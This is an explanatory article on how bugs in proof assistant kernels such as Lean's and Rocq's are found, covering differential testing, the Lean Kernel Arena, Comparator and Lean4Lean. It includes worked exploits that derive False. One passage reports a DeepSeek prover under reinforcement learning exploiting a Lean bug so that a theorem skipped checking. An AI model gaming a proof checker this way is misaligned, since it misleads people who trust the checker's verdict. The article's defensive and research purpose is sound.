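# Deliberate search for bugs in proof assistant kernels

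## What a proof assistant kernel checks and what counts as a kernel bug

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to check long proofs, and engineers use them to prove properties of software. For example, CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a Coq proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program does.

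Proof assistants are large, but most of their code can contain mistakes without harming the theorems, because a much smaller program called the kernel checks each finished proof and makes the final decision. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing proof checkers, connects this design with the "de Bruijn criterion", under which a reader can ignore how a proof was found and rely on the kernel alone. No later step catches a mistake in the kernel, so people search for such mistakes deliberately. They run independent checkers on the same proof, write new checkers, generate test proofs, commission audits and, lately, use language models.

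### One theorem on its way to the kernel

The guide contains a definition and a theorem small enough to follow all the way through Lean. Lightly rewritten, they read:

```
def plusOne (x : Nat) : Nat := x + 1
theorem plusOne_is_next (n : Nat) : plusOne n = Nat.succ n := rfl
```

The first line defines a function that adds one to a natural number. The second states that for every n, the result is the successor of n, the next natural number. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, a claim that the two sides are the same.

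A program called the elaborator supplies the many details that this text leaves out. It works out that the equals sign compares natural numbers, looks up which operation the plus sign stands for, and expands `rfl` into a full proof term, which is a function that takes any n and returns a proof that `plusOne n` equals itself. In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking the type of a term. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains this correspondence for Coq.

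The kernel first checks that the theorem's name is new, that its statement is a type, and that no variable is unbound. It then infers what the proof term proves, which is "for every n, `plusOne n` equals `plusOne n`". The user's statement is that `plusOne n` equals the successor of n, so the kernel must check whether the two statements match. It replaces `plusOne` with its definition, substitutes n for x to get n + 1, and computes the addition to get the successor of n. The statements match, so the kernel adds the theorem to the environment, the store of accepted declarations that later proofs may cite.

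If a faulty elaborator had sent the same proof with the claim that `plusOne n` is n + 2, the kernel would have computed one successor on the left and two on the right, and rejected the proof. Because the kernel catches such errors, Lean's developers can let users write proof-building programs of any complexity.

### The rules behind the verdict

*Type checking* means inferring an expression's type from its parts and checking that the parts fit together. When a term applies a function to an argument, the kernel infers the argument's type and compares it with the type the function expects. Applying `plusOne` to a piece of text fails this comparison.

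*Definitional equality* is the equality that the kernel decides by computation, without a proof. The Lean Language Reference lists the permitted steps, which include unfolding definitions and substituting arguments into functions. In *Notes on Lean*, for example, "two" and "the successor of one" are definitionally equal because both reduce to zero with two successors applied. Some rules go beyond computation, such as the rule in Lean's kernel that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal.

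An *inductive type* is a type defined by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a number already built. Some definitions would lead to contradictions, so the kernel checks each new one. For instance, it rejects a type whose values are built from functions that take values of that same type as input.

The kernel derives a *recursor* from each accepted list, which is the rule for defining functions and proofs over the type's values. For the natural numbers, the rule requires a result for zero and a way to get the result for n + 1 from the result for n. Doubling, for example, gives 0 for zero and adds 2 at each later step. When applied to proofs, the same rule is mathematical induction.

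*Universe levels* are needed because types themselves have types. In Lean, the natural numbers belong to `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, `Type 1` belongs to `Type 2`, and so on, so no type of types contains itself. *Notes on Lean* remarks that Girard's paradox, a contradiction similar to the paradoxes of early set theory, can be derived in some typed systems without such levels.

The *termination requirement* is that a recursive function must stop on every input. Lean and Rocq check this in different places. In Lean, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions*, the elaborator has to justify a recursive function before the kernel will use it in proofs, most simply by translating it into uses of the recursor, which cannot run forever. Lean accepts a countdown that matches a number as n' + 1 and calls itself on n'. A countdown that tests for zero with a Boolean comparison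 and then subtracts one also stops on every input, but Lean's automatic analysis fails to show this and reports an error. Rocq's kernel takes recursive definitions directly, and its guard checker tests whether the recursion ends. A mistake in the guard checker is therefore a kernel bug, and Monniaux and Boulmé single out the guard and universe checks as places where critical bugs have occurred.

### Why one wrong acceptance is enough

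The documentation of several systems uses nearly the same example to show what termination checking is for. Suppose that a kernel admitted a function f on the natural numbers with

f(n) = f(n) + 1.

No function satisfies f(n) = f(n) + 1, and a computer evaluating f(0) would need f(0) first and would never finish. But if a proof assistant accepts this equation as a definition, proofs can use it as a fact. The Isabelle manual and *Proving Program Termination*, part of the documentation for Imandra, a tool for reasoning about programs, both subtract f(n) from each side to get 0 = 1.

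A proof of 0 = 1 leads to a proof of any statement in two steps. The first step uses the recursor to define a property P that is True at zero and False at every successor. P(0) has a proof, and since 0 = 1, that proof is also a proof of P(1), which is False. The second step uses the recursor of False. In Lean, False is an inductive type with no way to build a value, so its recursor has no cases to cover and produces a proof of any statement, including both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

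Rocq has an option that switches off the guard checker, and Monniaux and Boulmé use it to prove False in four lines. They define a function `loop` that takes a number, calls itself on the same number, and is declared to return a value of whatever type the caller chooses. Choosing the type False gives a proof of False. A bug that makes the guard checker accept a disguised version of `loop` has the same effect even when the checker is on.

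If a kernel has a soundness bug, its acceptance of a proof no longer guarantees that the theorem holds. Users of a proof assistant rely on that guarantee whenever they do not read the proof. Theorems already in the library are not necessarily wrong, since their proofs are as good as before unless checking them involves the faulty code.

### Soundness bugs, completeness bugs and faults elsewhere

According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, if the operator allows only Lean's three official axioms (statements accepted without proof), the kernel should not accept a proof of False from any input file. A *soundness bug* violates this standard by making a checker accept an invalid proof. Monniaux and Boulmé describe one that Coq once had in its virtual machine, which was added to the kernel to speed up computation. The bug made it possible to prove False using inductive types with more than 255 constructors.

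A *completeness bug* is the opposite defect, in which a checker rejects a valid proof. Lean's rules let the kernel compute with an unknown proof of certain equalities, because all such proofs are identical. A checker that lacked this rule would reject some proofs that the official kernel rightly accepts. This would inconvenience users, but it would not cause the checker to accept a false theorem. The countdown with the Boolean test is not a completeness bug, because Lean's rules for automatic termination proofs are not guaranteed to cover it.

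Sometimes the checker crashes or runs out of memory or time before it accepts or rejects a proof. This matters when comparing checkers. According to the guide, large Lean libraries contain proofs that are quick to check only along paths that the official kernel handles fast, so a new checker may time out on a proof without rejecting it.

Many alarming demonstrations involve no kernel bug. The simplest way to go wrong is to add an axiom. Monniaux and Boulmé imagine a programmer who wants to declare a natural number smaller than 10 but types "smaller than 0" by mistake. False then follows, yet the kernel has worked correctly, since it checks only what follows from the axioms. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

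A misstated theorem is harder to spot. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), a proposal on the Lean community's forum, gives a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign on natural numbers mean multiplication. The second proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel accepts the proof because the statement it checks is that one times zero is zero, which is true. Lean's standard tools, including the listing of axioms, reported no problem, and the display still showed 1 + 0 = 0.

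Problems can also come from the compiler and the runtime, the software that turns Lean definitions into machine code and runs them. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) describes a bug that the security firm's staff found in one of Lean's string functions while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. A user can ask Lean to trust the result of compiled code inside a proof. Combining the two results then proves that the empty string equals a non-empty string. Fermat's theorem follows from that contradiction, and the editor shows its usual marks of approval. Trail of Bits said this was not a kernel soundness issue, and the list of axioms supports that view, because it warns anyone who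 checks it by showing a fourth axiom, which records that the proof relies on the compiler.

### What everyday use tests

Lean and Rocq users put a great many proofs through their kernels, but soundness bugs mostly do not surface quickly this way because the proofs in a library are valid. Running a kernel over a library does reveal completeness bugs, where the kernel rejects a proof it should accept. It provides almost no evidence about soundness bugs, where the kernel accepts a proof it should reject. Even a program that accepted every input would pass this test on any library.

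Users often write wrong proofs, but the elaborator and the proof-building programs usually reject them before they reach the kernel. Occasionally a buggy proof-building program produces a malformed term that does reach the kernel. To expose a kernel bug, that term would have to contain an error the kernel fails to detect, and someone would have to notice that the resulting theorem is false.

Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of about one critical bug a year in Coq, but still consider it highly unlikely that such a bug has made CompCert's proof wrong. For that to happen, CompCert's developers would have had to hit a bug by accident, in a way that looks innocent in the source code and that justifies an incorrect optimisation too rare for testing to find. This would be a strong argument for trusting CompCert, but it depends wholly on the developers' good faith.

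### Who is writing the proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* bases its advice on whether a proof attempt is honest or malicious. An attempt is honest if it aims at a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes or uses buggy helper programs. It is malicious if the code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs. For an honest user in everyday work, the check marks in the editor are enough. The remaining dangers are mostly that a theorem does not mean what its author thinks, or that a proof is unfinished somewhere among the results it builds on.

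Metaprograms are user code that builds terms and declarations directly, and in Lean they can perform arbitrary actions when they run. A hostile metaprogram can give the kernel declarations that no elaborator would have produced, and it normally runs in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note of 22 July, describes a soundness bug that can be exploited only from inside that process, and adds that a malicious metaprogram there already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. A tool called comparator protects against interference with the kernel by building the suspect proof in a sandbox, writing it to an export file, and having the kernel or an external checker examine that file where the metaprogram cannot reach it. It also compares the proved statement with a trusted copy, which catches tricks like the redefined plus sign.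 Comparator does not protect against a kernel that wrongly accepts the exported proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), published six days later, reports a soundness bug that an attacker could exploit even through comparator. Whether the bad proof survives export therefore matters a great deal when assessing a kernel bug.

An automated prover can learn to exploit bugs even if nobody intends it to. Developers train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is rewarded for those the checker accepts. Rute worried that a model trying millions of things would find a flaw by chance and then learn to repeat it. In his example, a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek had found a bug that made Lean skip a theorem instead of adding it to the environment. The prover triggered the bug with ordinary proof commands, without a purpose-written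 metaprogram. The theorem never reached the kernel, so the kernel had not misjudged the proof, but training would reward exploiting a real soundness bug in the same way. *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the intentions of the people who run the model.

In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey objected that rechecking a proof together with everything it depends on is suitable for a high-profile result but far too slow for a training loop. Companies do accept weaker checks to save time. The documentation of *verify proof*, a checking service from the AI mathematics firm Axiom Math, states that the tool trusts the Lean environment to behave correctly so that it can scale, and that a creative enough adversary could use metaprogramming to get an invalid proof accepted. It refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that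 run each proof in isolation.

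## Running independent checkers on the same proof

Checking a proof with a second program can reveal that the kernel was wrong to accept it. If someone else wrote that program, it probably has different bugs, so one checker may reject an invalid proof that the other accepts. Differential testing applies this idea systematically by giving the same input to several programs that should agree and examining every disagreement.

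Lean suits this method because it has many external checkers that read a common file format. The two mentioned most often are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Lean4Lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean.

### From a theorem to a set of verdicts

The tester starts with lean4export, a program that reads a compiled Lean file and writes out a chosen declaration with everything it depends on. For the theorem `plusOne_is_next`, the export file would hold the theorem and its proof term, the definition of `plusOne`, the natural numbers with their recursor, addition, and equality. The file is JSON text in which every node of every expression has its own entry, and entries refer to each other by number. In the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), James Hanson counted 572 lines in the export of `Nat.add_succ`, a theorem about adding a successor that takes two lines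 in the source.

A checker has to turn these entries into its own representation of terms. Snir Broshi said in the same thread that this step could count as trusted code, because a mistake there could change what a theorem means. A mistake in lean4export would be harder to notice, since every checker reads the same file and would get the same wrong statement.

The tester then runs each checker on the file, with a time limit, and records whether it accepts, rejects, declines, crashes or runs out of time. A checker declines a file that uses a feature it does not support. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker that exits with a separate code in this case instead of reporting a rejection. Unlike a rejection, which is evidence against any program that accepted the file, declining is no evidence either way.

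| Official kernel | External checkers | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | All accept | The proof is valid, or every program is wrong |
| Accepts | At least one rejects | A soundness bug in the official kernel, a completeness bug in the external checker, a mismatch of Lean versions, or a corner case with no settled answer |
| Rejects | At least one accepts | A soundness bug in the external checker, a completeness bug in the official kernel, or a corner case with no settled answer |
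| Rejects | All reject | The proof is invalid, or every program has the same gap |
| Either verdict | Declines, crashes or times out | No evidence about the proof, though a crash may be worth fixing |

Differential testing cannot reveal an invalid proof that every checker accepts, because it detects only disagreements. An attacker can deliberately write such a proof. The Lean Language Reference reports that Ramana Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited a bug in the official kernel and an unrelated bug in the independent checker nanoda.

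### Finding out which program is wrong

Some disagreements come from the test set-up. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, Lean4Lean's results depend on the Lean version it was built for, because it checks that Lean's most basic definitions are the ones it expects. In February 2026 Joachim Breitner updated some test files so that nanoda would accept a proof, and Lean4Lean then began to fail on them. Once the tester has ruled out such causes, it helps to know which declaration the programs first disagree on and which rule each applied there.

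In one case the fault was in nanoda. An export file includes the recursor for each inductive type, and a checker must derive the recursor itself and compare it with the one in the file. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* explains that a checker that mistakenly compares the file's rules with themselves will accept any rules. The test file gives the natural numbers a false rule, under which a recursive function returns its result for zero at every successor. Addition by recursion on the second number would then give 0 + (m + 1) = 0 for an unknown m. Setting m to zero gives 0 + 1 = 0, but the checker's built-in arithmetic for actual numbers gives 0 + 1 = 1, so 0 = 1. Nanoda accepted the file until Bailey fixed the checker.

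Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* documents another case, in which the fault was in the official kernel. The test file stores a Boolean value, true or false, inside a proof of a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a kernel must not let anyone read the Boolean back out. The affected kernels failed to recognise that the proof's type was a proposition and allowed the read. Two proofs that counted as equal could then give different Booleans, which made False provable. Four versions of the official kernel accepted the file, the latest from August 2026. Other kernels rejected it, some at the definition of the type and some at the attempt to read the Boolean, so a tester would look for the missing check in those two places.

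### Disagreements without a right answer

Both of these files end in a proof of False, so any program that accepts them is wrong. Many disagreements don't come with a test oracle (a way to tell which answer is correct). For example, two checkers may treat an odd definition differently even though nobody knows how to derive anything false from it. The tester then needs a document that specifies Lean's rules.

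Lean has no complete document of this kind. Breitner wrote that checker authors had little to rely on apart from the official kernel, and he asked whether the specification was simply that kernel, including its gaps and corner cases. If it were, nothing the official kernel did could count as a bug. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro formalized Lean's typing rules but had not finished the treatment of inductive types. He also had to downgrade a central property, that all types of a given term are definitionally equal, from a theorem to a conjecture because his earlier proof contained an error.

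In one small example, from the day the Arena launched, nanoda accepted declarations marked as theorems whose statements were not propositions. Hanson asked whether this mattered, since the difference between a theorem and a definition is nearly cosmetic at that level. Breitner agreed that nobody could prove False this way, but he thought it best for checkers to give the same verdict, and both the official kernel and Lean4Lean checked that a theorem's statement is a proposition. Bailey added the check to nanoda within the hour.

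Other corner cases are still open. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs many checkers on a shared set of tests, lists 30 tests without an expected answer. One is `eta-ctor`, whose name suggests that it tests the eta rule for structures, by which a pair equals the pair built from its two components. In the copy of the site from 28 November 2026, 11 entries accept the file, 24 reject it and one declines. Release v4.35.0 of the official kernel rejects the file and a development build from 14 November accepts it, so a tester who used the official kernel as the oracle would get a different expected answer from each of these versions.

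Another is `alg-conv-trans-acc`, which has two companion files. Judging by their names, the companions each test whether a checker can confirm one equality by computation, say a = b and b = c, and the main file tests a = c directly. Of the 36 entries, 31 accept one companion and 33 accept the other, but none accepts the main file. Carneiro's rules make definitional equality transitive, so in theory a = c follows from the other two. The official kernel's procedure misses some equalities that the rules allow, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) notes that the procedure is therefore not transitive. Rejecting the main file contradicts the theory, but marking the rejection as wrong would put every checker at fault.

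The same release note shows why developers cannot simply add the missing equalities. An older version of the kernel stored equalities in linked groups, so it would accept a = c after confirming a = b and b = c. Its results then depended on the order of the checks, and a crafted file used this to derive False.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner opened the Arena's discussion thread on 19 January 2026. He limited the project to testing whether a given export file contains a good or bad proof, and left misleading statements and hostile metaprograms to other tools. By 25 February the Arena had five checkers: the official kernel, Lean4Lean, nanoda, a deliberately simple kernel by Breitner, and an unfinished one in Python. A full run took six hours on a weak machine. Writing the tests had already uncovered errors in nanoda and Lean4Lean. In March the Arena had seven kernels and 133 tests.

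The copy of 28 November has 36 entries and 277 tests, of which 97 are invalid proofs, 150 are valid ones and 30 have no set answer. The tests include a tutorial of 141 small files, each on a single feature of Lean's type system, and a 5.9 GB file containing all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The checkers are written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran, x86-64 assembly and TeX, the typesetting language.

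The ranking depends first on how many invalid proofs a checker accepts, with fewer being better. Ties go to the checker that rejects fewer valid proofs, then to the one that checks Mathlib faster, and finally to the one that declines fewer tests. Crashes and timeouts count as declined. These entries show how the order works out:

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | Time for Mathlib |
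|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16 minutes |
| official v4.35.0 | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 34 minutes |
| overfull | TeX | 80 / 0 / 17 | 100 / 0 / 50 | none |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40 minutes |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | none |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 91 / 6 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | none |

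The Arena's ranking barely penalizes a checker for declining a test. The TeX checker therefore ranks above Lean4Lean, although it gave no verdict on 67 of the 247 tests that have a set answer. Lean4Lean attempted all 247 and rejected every invalid proof, but it ranks lower because it also rejected seven valid ones. Even a program that declined every test would rank above Lean4Lean. For someone choosing a second checker for a real proof, the number of declined tests therefore matters more than the ranking suggests. According to its own description, the Vow checker is sound by construction on whatever it accepts, but it accepts two invalid proofs in the Arena.

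Of the 36 entries, 27 accept none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine accept between one and six. The tests are public, and Breitner designed the tutorial so that authors could correct their programs until each test passed. Rejecting every invalid proof therefore mainly shows that a checker avoids errors someone has already thought of. The entries are also not all independent. Some differ only in how their authors compiled them, and Carneiro derived Lean4Lean directly from the official C++ code, so it probably shares some of that code's bugs.

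The Arena calculates times from instruction counts, so machine speed does not affect them. The fastest checker takes about a minute to check a library that takes the official kernel more than half an hour. At that speed, a project could check its whole library a second time after every change. Results are harder to compare over time because tests, checkers and Lean versions all change. The Arena therefore runs in rounds, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns that results are only really comparable within the same round. No round had closed by the end of August.

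### When the kernel's arithmetic is wrong

Arithmetic shows what a second implementation can add. A kernel that followed the logical definitions would compute 1000 + 1000 one successor at a time. Lean's kernel saves time by passing calculations on actual numbers to compiled routines, which use the C library GMP for very large numbers. The theorems in Lean's library still follow from the logical definitions, so if a routine and a definition disagree on even one input, a proof can use both answers to derive a contradiction.

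Markus Himmel found such a disagreement on 31 January 2021, in that day's development build of Lean 4. Himmel (2021), in *Contradiction?*, posted a proof of False one line long and asked whether he was doing something stupid. The proof concerns the remainder on division by zero. Every function in Lean must return a value, and Lean defines the remainder of n divided by zero as n. The compiled routine returned 0. The two results for n = 1 are

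1 mod 0 = 1 (by a library theorem)

1 mod 0 = 0 (by the kernel's computation)

and together they give 0 = 1. Carneiro located the faulty line within ten minutes and found the same mistake in the separate routine for large numbers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a fix later that day. This was a true kernel soundness bug, and the list of axioms gave no warning: `#print axioms` reported that the proof depended on none.

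A checker with its own, correct remainder function would have computed 1 and rejected the proof. But nobody could run a complete second checker on Lean 4 at the time. According to Carneiro, the redesign from Lean 3 to Lean 4 had made the old external checkers unusable, and he presented Lean4Lean in 2024 as the first complete replacement. Himmel therefore did not find the bug by comparing kernels.

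By 2026 the comparison was possible, and the concern had shifted to bugs in GMP itself. Lean 4.33.1 requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in older versions can give Lean wrong results in rare cases. The portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The Lean Language Reference says that kernels without GMP will catch the resulting bad proofs. Nanoda is one such kernel, since it does its large-number arithmetic with a library written entirely in Rust. Lean 4.33.1 also limits numbers in the kernel to 128 MB by default, which keeps calculations in a range where GMP has been used extensively.

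The same release fixed a counter that Lean's runtime uses to manage memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and use this to prove False. Nanoda was not affected because it does not use Lean's runtime. Lean4Lean is a Lean program and runs on it, so separate checking code alone would not have protected it. How independent two checkers are depends on their libraries and runtimes as well as on who wrote their rules.

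Mistakes like Himmel's still turn up in new checkers. The Arena has two tests for the base-2 logarithm, `nat-log2-not-native` and `nat-log2-not-native-bad`. Their names suggest that a checker must use the file's definition instead of a built-in shortcut. The Java checker tenet-jvm rejects the valid file and accepts the invalid one, while tenet, a related checker in C#, gets both right.

### What Comparator adds

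All of these comparisons start from an export file whose origin is trusted. Comparator, introduced in the first section, adds protection against misleading statements and hostile code. Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, explained the tool's design before its release in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025).

The user writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement and the definitions it needs, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator trusts the challenge completely and assumes that the solution file may be hostile. It proceeds as follows:

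1. It compiles the challenge and loads it.
2. It compiles the solution in a sandbox.
3. It runs lean4export on the compiled solution in a separate process, also in a sandbox.
4. It reads the exported text and checks that no axiom outside the list appears.
5. It compares the target theorem's statement in both files, along with every definition that the statement relies on, directly or indirectly.
6. It runs the kernel on the solution.

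Step 3 uses a separate process because a compiled Lean file consists largely of memory addresses, which Lean follows without checking. An attacker might be able to make a file that takes control of the program that reads it. If that program were Comparator, the attacker could make it print an acceptance. With a separate exporter, the attacker can at most send Comparator misleading text, which still has to pass the remaining steps. Böving said the logic for the last three checks took only 176 lines.

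Step 5 compares the statements literally, so `n + 1` in the challenge does not match `Nat.succ n` in the solution, even though the kernel treats the two as equal. The design Böving described still had one gap, because a solution could alter a basic Lean definition that does not appear in the challenge and use the altered version in its proof. He thought this was unlikely to work in practice, and noted that nanoda or Lean4Lean could also check the exported text with little extra work.

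This option became important in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and surrounding code, and for most of the soundness fixes it states whether the bug affected Comparator's users. Three of the soundness bugs did not affect them, but two did because the bad proofs survived export. For such bugs, the note recommends also using an external checker like nanoda.

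Comparator also depends on the user to state the theorem correctly. Rute predicted that many challenge files would contain mistakes, and that people would often want to judge proofs that nobody had written a challenge for beforehand. Böving warned against automatically generating the challenge from a solution submitted by an AI, since the check assumes that the challenge is right. Speed is a smaller problem. Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a recent proof about one of Paul Erdős's problems, which Böving considered acceptable for a final verdict.

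### Rocq's coqchk

Rocq comes with a separate checker, coqchk, which reads compiled library files and rechecks their contents in a new process. Like Comparator, it guards against a plug-in or user program that interfered with the original session. It offers much less protection against mistakes in the kernel, because it links to Rocq's kernel library and calls the same functions for typing terms, deciding definitional equality and checking that recursion ends (the guard checker). Its own code mostly loads files, walks through their declarations and compares stored inductive types with freshly checked ones. If the guard checker wrongly accepts a recursive definition, coqchk will normally accept it too, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the guard checker is right.

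## Writing a second checker as a way to find errors in the first

Someone writing a new checker has to ask whether each rule is right and decide what the program should do in every case, including cases that the original handles by accident, through an unstated assumption or through an optimisation. This work can reveal bugs in the original before any test is run. Rocq's coqchk reuses the kernel's own functions, so its developers never had to reconsider whether those functions are right.

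Carneiro names three ways to prevent or correct mistakes in a kernel: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He thinks testing works poorly for soundness bugs because they tend to come from errors the developer never thought of and so never wrote a test for. Lean's history worried him. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel in any release. Lean 4 kept a C++ kernel but added fast arithmetic, nested inductive types (whose values can contain, for example, lists of values of the same type) and projections, which read a field of a structure directly. These additions introduced some soundness bugs, and Himmel's remainder bug was in the fast arithmetic.

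### Decisions the original never made explicit

Lean's shortcut for addition assumes that the constant named `Nat.add` really means addition. According to Carneiro, the C++ kernel does not check this. He wanted to be able to prove Lean4Lean's shortcut correct, and for that he needed two equations:

a + 0 = a

a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1

Lean4Lean therefore tests both when a file defines `Nat.add`. These tests guarantee, by induction on the second number, that the definition and the shortcut agree on all actual numbers. Without them, a file could define `Nat.add` as multiplication. The definition would then give 1 + 0 = 0 and the shortcut 1 + 0 = 1, so the checker would accept a proof of 0 = 1.

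Carneiro calls the missing check technically unsound, but adds that an attacker would have to replace the prelude, the file of basic definitions that Lean loads first, and that Lean does not support this. This defence is fair for ordinary users but weaker when the file comes from an attacker. Böving saw this kind of gap in Comparator's early design.

It was harder to decide how to handle `reduceBool`, which lets the kernel compile a true-or-false definition, run it and use the answer in a proof. When Carneiro announced Lean4Lean on the Lean forum in October 2023, he said that a recent discussion of `reduceBool` there had grown out of his work on reimplementing the kernel. To reimplement the feature, he had to know what the right answer should be. Breitner suggested unfolding the logical definition instead of running compiled code. Carneiro replied that this would often get stuck, because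 the compiler implements some functions outside Lean and the kernel has nothing to unfold. Programmers can also attach compiled code that does something different from the logical definition. Carneiro concluded that the feature was "unsound by design" and left it out. The omission matters little because Mathlib avoids `reduceBool`. The Trail of Bits proof of Fermat's theorem relied on the same kind of trust in compiled code.

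Developers of external checkers must also decide how much of the export file to trust. The file contains each recursor's rules and a flag for whether the recursor may compute with an unknown proof. A checker can copy both or work them out itself. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch in Rust that works out both. Nanoda's bug with the false recursor rule shows why this is safer.

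Someone who translates a kernel can also copy a decision without understanding or questioning it, and the translation then won't expose the assumption behind it. The C++ kernel has a flag called `cheapProj`, which makes it do less unfolding when it reads a field of a structure. In November 2023 Siddhartha Gadgil was adapting trepplein, an older external checker, to Lean 4, and his program kept running out of stack space on one large definition. He asked what the flag was for. Carneiro at first misremembered what it did, then said he had little insight into how and why the kernel passed such flags around. Carneiro had kept all the original's optimisations in his own translation because it is hard to tell which of them some unusual proof depends on.

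### Lean4Lean as a working checker

Carneiro called Lean4Lean a direct port of the C++ code. It infers types, decides definitional equality, handles all of Lean's inductive types and adds declarations to the environment, so it can replace the official kernel in a Lean program.

Carneiro released Lean4Lean on 13 October 2023 without having tried to run it, because he was afraid of what he would find. Six days later it could check the Lean package, which contains Lean's own compiler. Scott Morrison tried it on Mathlib, but stopped one run after eight hours and another after nine. Carneiro traced the problem to bugs in Lean4Lean, including one in a cache. On 30 October a complete run took 31 minutes, compared with 21 for the official kernel.

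The final version of the paper, which Carneiro published in 2026, gives these times on a laptop processor, using one thread:

| Library | Official kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 37.0 s | 44.6 s | 1.21 |
| Batteries (extended standard library) | 32.5 s | 45.7 s | 1.40 |
| Mathlib with both of the above | 44.5 min | 58.8 min | 1.32 |

Carneiro attributes the speed difference mainly to Lean's compiler and the way Lean represents data. Lean4Lean is fast enough for a project to run easily as a second check, but the soundness bug it is known for was found through an attempt to prove its code correct.

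### A soundness bug found by a failed proof

When Lean's kernel infers the type of a function, it finishes with a quick simplification. If a function doesn't use its argument, applying it to anything gives the function's body. Before using this shortcut, the kernel determines whether the body uses the argument by checking for loose variables, which are variables that nothing inside the body introduces.

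A simple program would search the whole body each time. Lean avoids this search by storing a number with every expression. The number is zero if the expression has no loose variables, and otherwise shows how far out the outermost one points. It occupies 20 bits of a 64-bit field, so it cannot exceed 1,048,575.

To prove the simplification correct, Carneiro had to prove that the stored number was always right. He could not, because the true number might not fit. Lean did check for overflow, but the check only printed an error message and then carried on with the default value, zero. This was the worst possible value, because the kernel then treated the expression as having no loose variables and used every shortcut that depends on that.

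Carneiro then worked backwards from the failed proof to an exploit. It uses a similar field in the expressions for universe levels. Let f(u) = max(0, u), which equals u for every level u. Applying f about 16.8 million times (2²⁴) still gives u, but the variable is now nested so deeply that the field overflows and Lean treats the expression as having no variable in it. Lean can then be led through these steps, where the exponent means repeated application:

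f^(2²⁴)(u) = f^(2²⁴)(v) for any levels u and v

u = v, since each side simplifies to its own variable

Prop = Type, by taking u = 0 and v = 1

Prop is the type of all propositions, and Type contains ordinary data types such as the Booleans. If the two are equal, the Booleans count as a proposition with true and false as its proofs, so Lean treats true and false as equal.

No user would write 16.8 million nested applications of max, so everyday proofs would not have triggered this bug. Comparing Lean4Lean with the official kernel would probably not have revealed it either, because both programs use the same data type for expressions and would have read the same wrong number. Lean4Lean imports that type from Lean, and the official kernel's C++ code reaches it through an interface.

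Lean's developers fixed the bug after Carneiro reported it. They moved the overflow check into C++ code that crashes the program, so nothing can use the zero. Carneiro points out that this does not repair his proof. Lean's logic still contains the 20-bit definition, which implies that the stored number is always below 2²⁰, but the true number has no such limit. His verification assumes that the two agree. He calls this assumption unsound, although a running program can never reach a case where it fails.

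### How much of Lean4Lean has a proof

In the 2023 discussion, Carneiro divided the soundness of Lean into two theorems. The first is that everything the kernel accepts follows from Lean's typing rules. The second is that those rules cannot prove False, because set theory contains a model of them. He was more worried about the kernel than about the rules, since a big program has many places for trivial errors.

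The kernel's functions call one another recursively, which makes them awkward to reason about. Carneiro found that every cycle of calls, except where a function calls itself directly, passes through at least one of four functions. One of the four decides definitional equality, two simplify expressions and one infers types. He wrote a specification for each. The one for the equality function requires that if it returns true for two well-typed expressions, then those expressions are equal under the typing rules. By the 2026 paper he had proved that all four meet their specifications, except for the parts that deal with the unfinished topics below.

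These specifications apply only when a function returns an answer. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand showed that computation in a theory like Lean's can go on forever, and Carneiro gives a short Lean example in which an equality check never finishes. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to the four functions. This limit can cause Lean4Lean to reject valid proofs, though never to accept invalid ones. It may explain some of Lean4Lean's rejections of seven valid proofs in the Arena, since Lean4Lean abandons six of them after about a second.

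The unfinished topics are substantial:

- inductive types and projections
- the code that adds declarations to the environment
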